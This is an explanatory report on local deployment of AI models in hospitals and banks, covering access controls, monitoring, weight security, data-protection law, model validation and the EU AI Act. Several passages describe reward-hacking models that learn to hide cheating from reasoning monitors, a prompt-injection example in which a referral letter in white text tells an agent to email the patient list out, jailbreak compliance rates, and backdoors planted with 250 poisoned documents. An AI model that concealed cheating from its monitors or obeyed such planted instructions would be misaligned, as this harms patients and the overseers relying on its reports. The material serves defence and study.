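An institution can start with access limits, since they work even if nobody reads the logs. A hospital can let the model open only the records that the logged-in employee may already see, cap the number of records per hour, and require a person to approve anything an agent wants to change or send. A thief with a nurse's login could then read only one ward's files. A bank could let an agent prepare a payment but not release it.

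Logs should connect each request to a named person, and the people who run the model shouldn't be able to edit those logs. For hosted models, Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* advises customers to have a person review flagged prompts, so that they can restrict or remove users who repeatedly break the rules.

Filter models can also run locally. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, sorts prompts and answers into categories of harm. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies text under a policy the customer writes. This suits a hospital better than a fixed list of harms, because its policy can allow discharge letters to describe overdoses but forbid requests for a colleague's records.

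The results were mediocre, though. OpenAI's test counted an answer as correct only if the model applied several policies correctly at once, and even the larger version passed less than half the time. OpenAI also noted that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples may do better, but few hospitals have even thousands of examples of their own staff misusing a language model.

An institution can look for patterns across requests by having a second local model read each account's log overnight. Open-weight models make this easier because many write out their reasoning before they answer and the institution can read all of it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic usually show customers only a summary. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o monitored a stronger OpenAI model for cheating on programming tasks. It caught about 95%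 of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and about 60% when it saw only the actions.

This is encouraging for a hospital that can't afford a monitor as strong as the model it watches. But the model cheated in a few known ways and had no incentive to hide it. Baker and colleagues also found that if developers penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model can learn to cheat without mentioning it there. A hospital that downloads a model may not know whether the developer did this.

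The best evidence for ordinary insider monitoring comes from patient records, not language models. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) covers 444 employees of a large American medical centre whom monitoring software had caught opening records without permission. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them and sent nothing to the other 225. Only 4 of those warned did it again, compared with 90 of the others.

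| Group | Employees | Repeated the offence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got an email warning | 219 | 4 | 2% |
| Got no warning | 225 | 90 | 40% |

The effect is very large, even allowing for the lack of random assignment to the two groups. Culbertson also ran a company that sells this kind of monitoring. The study suggests that much of the benefit of a log comes from quickly telling people that the hospital has noticed what they did. This should also work on a doctor who asks the local model about a neighbour's test results. It wouldn't deter a thief using somebody else's login. The study also can't show how much snooping the software missed.

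None of this is a test of a complete local system. A convincing test would plant stolen accounts and disobedient agents in the traffic of a hospital's own model and measure how many the hospital's team found, how quickly, and with how many false alarms. A small hospital would probably do badly, because the same few people run the server, install the updates and answer the phone. Several hospitals could share a monitoring team, as some already share other security staff.

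### How much misuse to expect from a hospital or bank

A hospital's staff is much less likely than the general public to include someone who misuses a model, if only because the staff is small and the hospital knows everyone's name. If one person in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack, a public chatbot with 500 million users would have 5,000 such people. The university hospital in Magdeburg, with 5,511 employees, would most likely have none. The rate is invented, but the hospital's number stays small at any plausible rate.

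Some employees could do more harm than an average internet user. A university hospital has microbiologists with access to dangerous organisms, and a bank has engineers who understand payment systems. Their legitimate work also resembles misuse. When a bank's security team asks a model to find flaws in the bank's code, it sends much the same requests as an attacker would. The team's work will therefore cause false alarms, and an attacker who steals a team member's login will be hard to spot.

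Stolen logins probably account for most of the risk to outsiders. A thief who wants to attack someone with a strong closed model has good reason to use a bank's account rather than open his own, because the developer already trusts the bank. If the bank has ordinary zero data retention, the account also leaves less evidence. The developer therefore has good reason to do some monitoring of even its most respectable customers when they use the strongest models. There is less reason for its employees to read the text, because the bank also wants to catch the thief and can more easily recognise requests its engineer didn't send.

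Hospitals and banks are also more likely to be the targets of AI misuse than the source of it. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and demand money for it. A hospital can't prevent such attacks by monitoring its own model. It benefits when developers monitor other users' accounts, even if it never sends those developers a prompt, but only as long as criminals still need hosted models for such attacks.

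## Where model weights may be kept and how they are protected

Criminals who stole the weights of a strong model could run it themselves instead of relying on a hosted one. A developer that installs a closed model in a customer's building therefore has to prevent the customer's staff, and anyone who breaks in, from copying it. The customer may also want to protect the weights, because a model fine-tuned on patient or bank records can sometimes repeat parts of those records. Under European data-protection law, it is safest to treat such a model like the records themselves.

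### Personal data in the weights

Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to what comes next in each training text. The model mostly learns general patterns, such as how a discharge letter begins. But if a text is unusual or appears many times, the model may learn to continue it word for word. Germany's federal data-protection authority, the BfDI (2025), warned that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

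If a German hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own letters, as the radiation-oncology team in Erlangen did, someone who types the first half of a letter into the model might get back the second half, including the diagnosis.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data-protection authorities. In December 2024, at the Irish authority's request, it considered whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, in which case the GDPR wouldn't apply to it. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model is anonymous only if both of these are true for every person in the training data:

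- The likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the weights is insignificant.
- The likelihood that someone could obtain it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant.

Authorities have to consider all the means of extracting personal data from the model that the hospital or anyone else, including people who get the model by mistake, is reasonably likely to use. They may demand less testing for a model that only employees can reach than for one that anyone can download. A hospital's model might therefore pass while it is kept on an internal server and fail once the hospital publishes the weights.

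A filter that removes names from the answers helps with the second condition but not the first, because someone who has the weights can run them without the filter. The EDPB also warns that resistance to known attacks doesn't show that a model would resist others. A hospital that can't document its tests may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

### Hamburg's contrary view

Hamburg's data-protection authority, the HmbBfDI, had reached the opposite conclusion five months earlier in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). It argued that language models store no personal data, so merely keeping one on a server doesn't fall under the GDPR.

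The authority's first argument is that a model's weights reflect patterns in language and, unlike a vehicle's identification number, don't refer to a particular person. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights describe how likely such fragments are to follow each other.

The second argument is that extracting training text takes too much effort. European courts ignore methods of identification that are illegal or disproportionately laborious. An attacker needs expertise, as well as the original training data to tell a real record from an invented one. The HmbBfDI acknowledged a well-known attack that cost only $200, but objected that this covered the queries and not the specialists' time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

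The first argument is weak, because an ordinary text file also stores a name as numbers, one for each character, and still contains the name. The test should be whether someone can get the name back out. Hamburg's authority replied to a similar objection that no key can restore a model's whole training set the way a key restores an encrypted file. That is true, but a patient suffers harm if an attacker recovers even one letter from the training set. The argument about effort is better, though it gets weaker as attacks become easier. It also works poorly for a hospital's own staff, who can compare the model's output with the original letters.

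### Moving a fine-tuned model abroad

If the hospital wants a software company in India to maintain the model and has to send the company the weights, the two views lead to very different amounts of legal work.

| Question | EDPB's opinion | Hamburg's 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does the GDPR cover storage of the weights? | Yes, unless the model is anonymous | No |
| Is sending the weights to India a transfer of patient data? | Yes, unless the model is anonymous | No |
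| Does the hospital need a legal basis to fine-tune on patients' letters? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the GDPR cover personal data in prompts and answers? | Yes | Yes |
| If the original developer trained the model unlawfully, does that affect the hospital? | Possibly, so the hospital should check before using a model that contains personal data | No |

The hospital would ordinarily need standard contract terms and an assessment of Indian law to send the weights, in the view of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Hamburg's data protection authority takes a different view, under which the hospital could send the weights, but not the letters, without either. The authority still advised organisations to add filters against extraction, which is hard to reconcile with its view that the weights contain no personal data.

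The hospital may be able to avoid the problem if it used low-rank adaptation, as in Erlangen. It could send the company the original open-weight model, which anyone can download, and keep in Germany the small correction learned from its letters. The company could then maintain the server software but couldn't test the finished model.

In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, the law professor Pesch (2025) thinks all the important general models contain personal data, since researchers have extracted some from each of them. According to Pesch, an organisation that merely uses such a model hardly adds to the risk of extraction, but one that fine-tunes it should concentrate on whether someone could extract the records it added.

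### What has happened since

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) seems to have changed its position. In *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), it told Facebook and Instagram users that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into models. Pesch reports that the authority explicitly abandoned its earlier view at a Cologne court hearing about Meta's training, but cites two unnamed sources. According to *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025), an account of the case by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the authority also doubts how far Meta reduces the risk by removing details such as credit-card numbers. This evidence is partly second-hand, but a hospital would be unwise to rely on the 2024 paper.

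Courts have considered in copyright cases whether a model contains its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics that they could reproduce. A week earlier, a London court had found that an image model didn't store copies of its training pictures. Neither ruling settles what the GDPR requires, but the Munich judges clearly thought that a model can contain a text even when the text is split into fragments.

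The European Court of Justice complicated the question in September 2025, when it confirmed that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on who can identify the people in it. The European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR. EU governments removed it from their draft in February 2026, according to the IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026), and it was still missing in May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The court's ruling applies whether or not the test is added to the GDPR.

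The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July, explain how authorities should apply it. The Indian company would maintain the model on the hospital's behalf, so the hospital's ability to identify the patients matters. Because the hospital can identify them, the weights would be personal data in the company's hands even if nobody there could recognise anyone. If the hospital instead gave the weights to a research institute for the institute's own study, the institute's ability to identify patients would matter. But if the institute was likely to pass the weights on to someone who might be able to identify the patients, the weights would again be personal data. A contract that forbids passing them on helps but isn't enough by itself.

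The draft also contains a way to test whether a result reveals something about a particular patient. Let *D* be the hospital's letters, *D′* the same letters without that patient's, and *A* the training process. The hospital compares two models:

*A(D)* and *A(D′)*

Both models might predict that an 80-year-old with a broken hip needs physiotherapy, because most such patients do. If only *A(D)* gives the date of her operation, the model has retained information from her letter. This test is clear but slow, because checking ten patients separately at Erlangen's 58 hours per training run would take more than three weeks. A hospital could save computing time by planting a few invented letters in the training data and checking whether an expert can extract them from the model.

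The EDPB expects AI agents to make identifying people cheaper and faster, which further weakens Hamburg's argument about effort. The guidelines aren't final, and the consultation on them ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

### How closed models get into a customer's building

Developers of closed models worry about theft because they can't recall stolen weights, see how they are used or stop a thief from training away the model's refusals. An American developer may also need an export licence to send weights abroad. Still, some developers have put closed models on customers' hardware.

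Google supplies Gemini as part of a system and keeps as much control over that system as it can. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that the air-gapped version became generally available in August 2025, while the connected version was still in preview. Both use confidential computing to hide the weights from the customer. The connected version shuts down soon after losing contact with Google, so a thief who took the machine couldn't use it for long. The air-gapped version has no such safeguard, so Google has to rely much more on the hardware and the customer.

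Google named no bank or hospital among the early customers. Smaller institutions may prefer to rent. Cirrascale, which sells access to Gemini on Google's system, advertises it as running on the customer's "own infrastructure" but also "inside Cirrascale infrastructure". The two phrases may refer to different buildings, so a hospital should ask who owns the server room.

*OpenAI and The Future of Self-Hosted Software* (Miller, 2025) describes how engineers carried the weights of OpenAI's o3 model by hand into an American national laboratory where phones are banned. They installed the model on the laboratory's own supercomputer, without a connection to outside networks. Miller doesn't name the laboratory, but it was probably Los Alamos, since OpenAI had announced in January 2025 that it would put a model on a supercomputer there.

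Miller expects large companies to demand the same treatment, but Miller's company, Replicated, sells tools for installing software on customers' machines and would benefit from that demand. A nuclear-weapons laboratory is also an unusual customer. OpenAI could trust it with the weights because it has armed guards, staff with security clearances and decades of practice at keeping secrets, and those reasons don't apply to an insurance company.

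OpenAI's May 2026 agreement with the computer maker Dell is probably different, though it sounds similar. The companies said they would bring Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to customers' own data centres. The consultancy blog post *OpenAI + Dell Codex* (Digital Applied, 2026) presents this as the first way for regulated companies to run Codex on-premises. It quotes Dell executive Ihab Tarazi as saying that companies could "deploy AI where enterprise data already lives".

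An agent consists of a model and a program around it. The program opens files, runs commands and sends the relevant text to the model, whose output determines the next step. The program can run on a Dell server in a bank's basement while the model runs on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI and Dell planned to connect Codex, ChatGPT Enterprise and other "API-based solutions" to Dell's systems, and products reached through an API normally run on the developer's computers. The announcement, as Digital Applied describes it, doesn't mention installing any weights.

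The arrangement therefore appears to put the data and the agent's program on-premises, but not the model. A bank using it would still send extracts from its files to OpenAI and would need the same contract, transfer checks and retention terms as for any hosted model. Before signing, the bank could ask whether Codex would work without an internet connection.

### Confidential computing, step by step

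When a developer does install the weights, the customer owns the machine and can normally read everything in its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The details vary between manufacturers, but a typical system works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the customer. The customer can copy the file but can't use it without the key.
2. The server starts a protected virtual machine, a sealed-off computer within the computer. As the software loads, the processor calculates a short fingerprint of it. Changing a single character of the software would change the fingerprint.
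3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement, or attestation, shows which software is running and that it is running on genuine hardware. The GPU produces a statement of its own.
4. The developer's key service checks both signatures with the manufacturers' certificates, and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. If someone has added a program that copies the weights, the fingerprint won't match and the service refuses.
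5. If everything matches, the service sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can open.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory. The main processor encrypts whatever it writes to its memory chips, the data travels to the GPU in encrypted form, and the GPU blocks the rest of the computer from reading its memory.
7. The hospital's software checks the same statement, encrypts a prompt for the virtual machine and gets an encrypted answer back. When the machine shuts down, it loses the key and has to ask for it again.

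A developer can control a connected machine by refusing to resend the key that decrypts the model weights. An air-gapped machine can't reach a key service outside the building, so a system on site has to hold or release the key. The customer then has everything needed to run the model, and the developer depends on the hardware to prevent copying.

Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in this hardware that an attacker with physical access to the machine can exploit. In 2025, academic teams defeated protections in Intel and AMD processors with fairly cheap equipment, and in some cases could forge the signed statement. A thief could use a forged statement to make the key service accept an unprotected machine as safe. The manufacturers replied that their products aren't designed to withstand such physical attacks, and that customers should control physical access to the servers.

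This is a reasonable answer for a cloud company, which has guards and locked cages and keeps customers out of the building. It is much less reassuring to a developer whose model sits in a customer's building, because the customer decides who may enter the server room. Even if the customer is a well-known bank, which has little reason to steal a model and would risk a huge lawsuit, the developer has to worry about the bank's technicians, its maintenance contractors and any criminal who bribes one of them.

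### Which security level a bank or hospital could meet

In 2024, the American research organisation RAND published five security levels for model weights. Each level corresponds to a stronger attacker, described by the people, time and money available for the theft. The last column of the table is an estimate for banks and hospitals and is not part of RAND's scale.

| Level | Attacker that the defences should usually stop | Approximate resources | Who could meet it? |
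|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Nearly any bank or hospital |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Most banks and well-run hospitals |
| 3 | Criminal organisation or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million | Large banks, with effort; very few hospitals |
| 4 | Ordinary operation by a leading cyber power | 100 experts, a year, $10 million | Probably no bank or hospital |
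| 5 | Top-priority operation by a leading cyber power | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion | No bank or hospital |

To protect their payment systems, large banks already do much of what level 3 requires. They restrict entry to their data centres, require two people to approve sensitive changes, and monitor their networks around the clock. Hospitals, by contrast, have public corridors and small IT departments, and criminal gangs regularly break into their systems. Even Change Healthcare, which handles payments for much of the American health system, suffered a severe attack in 2024 after criminals used a stolen login on a remote-access service that didn't require a second proof of identity.

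The security level a customer needs depends on what the model can do. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended RAND's level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. A good hospital could probably meet level 2. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened security around its strongest model, aiming to stop most criminal groups but not the most capable states. A customer would need something close to level 3 to match that protection.

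Among other measures, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because weights are much larger than answers. If 100 hospital employees each receive 25 tokens a second, the answers take up about 10 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a thief would need more than three years to send out a one-terabyte model. But a network limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, so an on-premises model also needs encryption and a locked door.

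RAND also advised developers to keep few copies of their weights, but selling models for on-premises use creates more copies. If a developer installs a model at 100 hospitals, and each independently has a 1% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 63%. A single theft would be enough to expose the model. This is a good reason for developers to install their strongest models only at a few well-guarded sites, which would include some large banks but hardly any hospitals.

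A hospital that runs an open-weight model has an easier task because it doesn't have to keep the original weights secret. It should still check the downloaded file against the hash the developer published, since an intruder who altered the weights could, for example, make the model omit allergies from its letters. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on patients' letters, it should delete old versions and backups of the fine-tuned weights on the same schedule as the letters.

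## Who tests, updates and answers for a locally run model

An institution that runs a model on its own machines decides when that model changes. A bank can test downloaded weights and know that it will still be running the same ones next year. But it also has to find the model's faults, install security fixes and decide when to replace the model. A hosting provider would do some of this work for it. Regulators mostly hold the institution responsible for the results wherever the model runs. Under the EU's AI Act, a hospital that builds its own system may also take on duties that a software supplier would otherwise have.

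### How far a fixed model stays the same

Hosted models can change a lot between versions. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, though the June version did better on some other tasks. A customer that had tested the March version could no longer rely on its own test results.

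OpenAI and Anthropic reduce this problem by offering dated versions that stay fixed until the company retires them. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. A bank that downloads a model's weights can keep an old version indefinitely, in case a customer or supervisor later asks why the model left a deadline out of a complaint summary.

The same weights don't always give the same answer. Software normally picks each token partly at random. Engineers can turn this off so that the model always picks the most probable token, as Xu and colleagues did for their tests in Lausanne. Even then, answers can vary. In 2025, the American company Thinking Machines Lab turned the randomness off, asked an open-weight Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens.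 After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the numbers matters:

*(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1*

A server adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is processing at once, so one employee's answer can change with the number of requests other employees are sending. Thinking Machines rewrote the software to keep the order fixed and got 1,000 identical answers to the same prompt. The rewritten software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test. A bank with its own server can accept that delay for work it may have to reproduce, but a customer of a hosted service has that choice only if the provider offers fixed-order processing.

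To reproduce an old summary, the bank therefore has to keep the weights, the version of the serving software, the settings, the standing instructions and the complaint.

### How American banks manage model risk

Banks have long used mathematical models to set loan prices and detect fraud, and supervisors expect them to check those models. In April 2026, the three main American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes practices that a bank could apply to a complaints desk like this:

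- Inventory: the bank records which model it uses, for what purpose, who is responsible for it and what its known limits are.
- Validation: people with enough expertise and independence to object examine the design and compare the model's output with what really happened, normally before anyone relies on it. If the bank has to start earlier, it limits the use or watches it more closely.
- Monitoring: the bank keeps checking after launch, because its products and customers change even if the model doesn't.

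A model gets more scrutiny if a lot of business depends on it or if the bank uses it to meet a legal requirement. The bank should also validate models it buys, even when the seller keeps the code and training data secret.

However, the guidance doesn't cover language models, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves each bank to work out suitable controls. For the models it does cover, the guidance is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank won't face criticism solely for departing from it. The regulators planned to ask for public comments on generative AI, according to KPMG (2026).

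The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, filled part of this gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI, following a recent executive order. The framework's main idea is that controls should depend on the harm a failure could do, not on how sophisticated the model is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

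The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), stresses that the OCC's framework sets no requirements for banks. It suggests that banks might reassess a use after a material change, record a model's origin, and adapt their validation to models whose answers vary or whose supplier keeps updating them.

American banks therefore have no binding rulebook to follow when examiners ask about language models. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

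### Why a changing model strains this process

Validating a language model takes a lot of reading. Suppose a bank wants to show that serious errors in its complaint summaries are rare. If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen summaries and find no serious error, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly:

*3 ÷ n*

If reviewers check 300 summaries and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is probably below 0.1%, they need to check 3,000 summaries without finding an error. At five minutes each, that takes 250 hours, or more than six weeks for one full-time employee. If they find an error, they need a larger sample to support the same claim.

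A new version of the model may make different errors, so the bank has to repeat its tests. With a hosted model, it must finish them before the provider retires the old version. Sixty days' notice is enough time to retest one complaints tool, but a large bank may have hundreds of uses of the same model and only a few people qualified to check them. A bank that runs the model itself can spread the work out, though it should still run a smaller test whenever it updates the serving software or rewrites the model's instructions.

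Bankers seem to find suppliers' models hard to supervise. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey of 230 American bank professionals, about 35% said monitoring a supplier's model for changes in performance was the hardest risk to manage. Another 27% chose the lack of information about how such models work. An open-weight model helps more with the first problem than the second, because most developers publish the weights but not the training data.

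Freezing a model also has drawbacks. DeepSeek released an update of its R1 model in May 2025, four months after the original, and reported that the update produced made-up content 45% to 50% less often in tasks such as summarising. A hospital running the original would not benefit until its own staff installed and tested the update. A frozen model also lacks information about drugs approved after its training, unless the hospital supplies it in the prompt.

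### Official tests of open-weight models

Few hospitals can test a model for every kind of fault, so they rely partly on outside evaluations. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, published one of the most detailed, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It covers the family of models that Chinese hospitals and banks had been installing.

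CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. It ran DeepSeek's weights itself rather than using the company's hosted service. GovConExec reported that the DeepSeek models complied with 94% of malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on DeepSeek were also 12 times more likely to be hijacked than those built on the American models.

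An attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. A referral letter might contain an instruction, in white text, to email the patient list to an outside address. This matters more to a hospital than malicious requests from its staff, because it can happen without any of them misbehaving. A closed network would block that email, but it wouldn't stop the agent from following an instruction to change a record inside the hospital.

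CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which wants American AI companies to succeed abroad, so its choice of tests may not be neutral. But the gaps are too large for the choice of tests to explain all of them. One of the American models in the comparison, gpt-oss, is open-weight, so a model can have public weights and still resist such attacks fairly well.

Newer Chinese models have become harder to hijack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested what was probably the strongest open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. The testers hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and never hijacked the model. When they used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but less time than closed American ones.

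GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It turned down most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests but never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI adds that anyone who hosts the model can remove the refusals altogether.

Ubicloud, a cloud company, found that two recent open-weight models, Kimi and Nemotron, scored within 1.4 points of a Claude model on well-known safety tests. In its blog post, the company warns buyers not to rely on those tests alone, because most leading models now score close to the maximum.

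Before testing GLM-5.2, CAISI repeated two of the developer's own tests to make sure that it had installed the model correctly and that compressing the weights hadn't damaged it. On mathematics tests, leaving out the developer's recommended instructions lowered scores by 5% to 10%. A hospital that doesn't repeat the developer's tests might blame the model for a mistake in its own settings.

Outside tests still can't show how a model will handle one hospital's letters. Xu and colleagues offer their Lausanne tests as a template that other hospitals can use with their own records. They rejected models that couldn't process 8,000 tokens at once or had too little French in their training data, which ruled out some medical models. The newest model they tested came out in January 2025, and they published their results in September 2026. A hospital that doesn't have to publish its tests can work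 faster, but it would still need to repeat them for each model it considers.

### Security fixes and exposed servers

The software that runs a model needs security updates. In 2024, Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, had a flaw that let an attacker take over the server. Its developers fixed the flaw within days after the security company Wiz reported it. About a month later, Wiz reported that many servers on the internet were still running a vulnerable version. Each server's owner had to install the update, whereas a cloud company would have updated its own machines.

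Many owners don't put a password on the server. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but it has no built-in login, so an administrator who opens it to colleagues on other computers can easily open it to everyone. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for 293 days and reported in January 2026 that they found about 175,000 Ollama servers in 130 countries. Almost half had tool use switched on, so a stranger might be able to make them run programs or fetch data as well as write text.

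In March 2025, during the rush to install DeepSeek, the Chinese security company QiAnXin found 6,449 active Ollama servers, 88.9% of which had no protection against outsiders.

All three companies sell security services. Their scans count only servers that outsiders can reach, many of which probably belong to hobbyists and small firms, so they can't show what share of hospitals have left a server exposed. They show that running a model on one's own hardware doesn't by itself make it private. A hospital with a competent network team can prevent this exposure in an afternoon.

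### The origin of the weights and the effects of fine-tuning

A hospital that downloads a model also has to trust whoever made the file. Some older file formats can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. In 2024, the security company JFrog found about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers, so the simplest precaution is to accept only these formats and download from the developer's own page.

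Comparing the file's hash with the published one shows that nobody altered it in transit, but not that the developer trained the model on clean data. Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in October 2025 that 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger. That number hardly changed between models with 600 million weights and models with 13 billion. Their trigger only made the model produce gibberish, and planting more dangerous behaviour may be harder. An ordinary test wouldn't find such a trigger, because the model behaves normally until someone types the right phrase. Closed models carry the same risk, but their developers can at least inspect the training data.

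Hospitals can also introduce faults themselves by fine-tuning a model, even for an innocent purpose. Qi and colleagues (2023) trained a small Llama 2 model on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and then gave it 330 harmful requests. It complied with 16.1% of them, up from 0.3% before the training. Mixing examples of good refusals into the training data reduced this increase but didn't eliminate it.

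This may matter little for a tool that only writes discharge letters, since doctors rarely ask it for anything harmful, but it matters a lot for a chatbot that answers patients, some of whom may ask about ways to hurt themselves. In either case, the hospital has to test the fine-tuned model again, because the developer's published safety results no longer describe it.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

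The AI Act divides responsibility among the developer of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it and the deployer, the Act's term for the institution that uses the system.

| Role | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Mistral | Document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data |
| System provider | A firm that sells a credit-scoring tool based on the model | For high-risk uses: manage risks, test accuracy, write technical documentation and complete a formal assessment before launch |
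| Deployer | A bank that uses the tool | For high-risk uses: follow the provider's instructions, have trained people oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months and report serious problems |

The EU AI Act excuses developers of free, open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". A hospital that downloads a small model may therefore get less information about it than a paying customer would.

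The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk uses. These include judging whether a person can get a loan, deciding on public benefits, prioritising emergency patients and running many medical devices. Summarising complaints for the employees who answer them probably isn't high-risk.

A bank that uses a general model for summaries becomes a provider if it starts scoring loan applicants with the model, even if it doesn't change the weights. It has given the system a new, high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The same happens if the bank substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one. An institution that builds a high-risk system for its own use is also a provider. These rules also apply to hosted models, but a hospital that downloads weights and writes the surrounding software has no supplier to do the provider's work.

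Fine-tuning rarely makes an institution the developer of a new model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, it generally does so when it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Meta used 1.3 million GPU-hours to train the model that the Erlangen team adapted, so the threshold would be about 433,000 GPU-hours. The team trained for 58 hours, which even on eight GPUs would be 464 GPU-hours, or about 0.1% of the threshold.

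| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 |
| Duties of model developers | August 2025, or August 2027 for models already on sale by then |
| Commission's power to fine model developers | August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as credit scoring | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2028 |

The last two dates come from a May 2026 deal between EU negotiators to postpone the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from that August. For now, a European bank that scores borrowers with a local model answers mainly to banking, consumer and data-protection law.

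### Criticism of the DeepSeek rollouts in Chinese hospitals

Zeng and colleagues asked in *JAMA* whether Chinese hospitals had adopted DeepSeek's models too fast, citing concerns about safety and security. The models can give false answers that sound plausible. A busy doctor may accept one, and checking every answer may delay urgent care. Zeng and colleagues also noted that running a model locally makes each hospital responsible for its security, and that many hospitals lack the staff and systems for this. QiAnXin's scan from the month before suggests that the security concern was justified.

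The commentary reports no harmed patients and includes no tests of the hospitals' systems. The danger of a rollout depends a lot on what the hospital uses the model for. Drafting a letter that a doctor then corrects is much safer than suggesting a diagnosis to a patient. Some Chinese authorities also distinguish between uses. In February 2025, for example, Hunan province told online hospitals not to let AI write prescriptions automatically.

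Other Chinese doctors have been more positive. Chang and colleagues, the neurosurgeons in Beijing, praised DeepSeek's low cost and its reasoning. They weren't replying to the *JAMA* commentary, and neither advantage resolves its main objection, because someone still has to check a cheap model that reasons well. The best reply would be a published count of errors from a hospital that has run the model for a year.

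### Keeping data safe and getting answers right

Local deployment involves two separate problems, though both sides of that argument tend to treat it as one decision. Yokota, writing about the discussion paper from Japan's Financial Services Agency, points out that keeping information inside the institution doesn't make the answers correct or ensure that only authorised employees can retrieve that information.

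The hospital in Erlangen trained its model on its own machines, but the model still wrote, in a letter about a patient with rectal cancer, that she had agreed to a treatment she had refused. Anyone approving such a system should ask who may see the data and, separately, who checks the output against the patient's notes and corrects it. Organizations that share a system, such as several regional banks running one together, also need to agree on who approves changes and who responds when something goes wrong.

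### Who can stop a failing model

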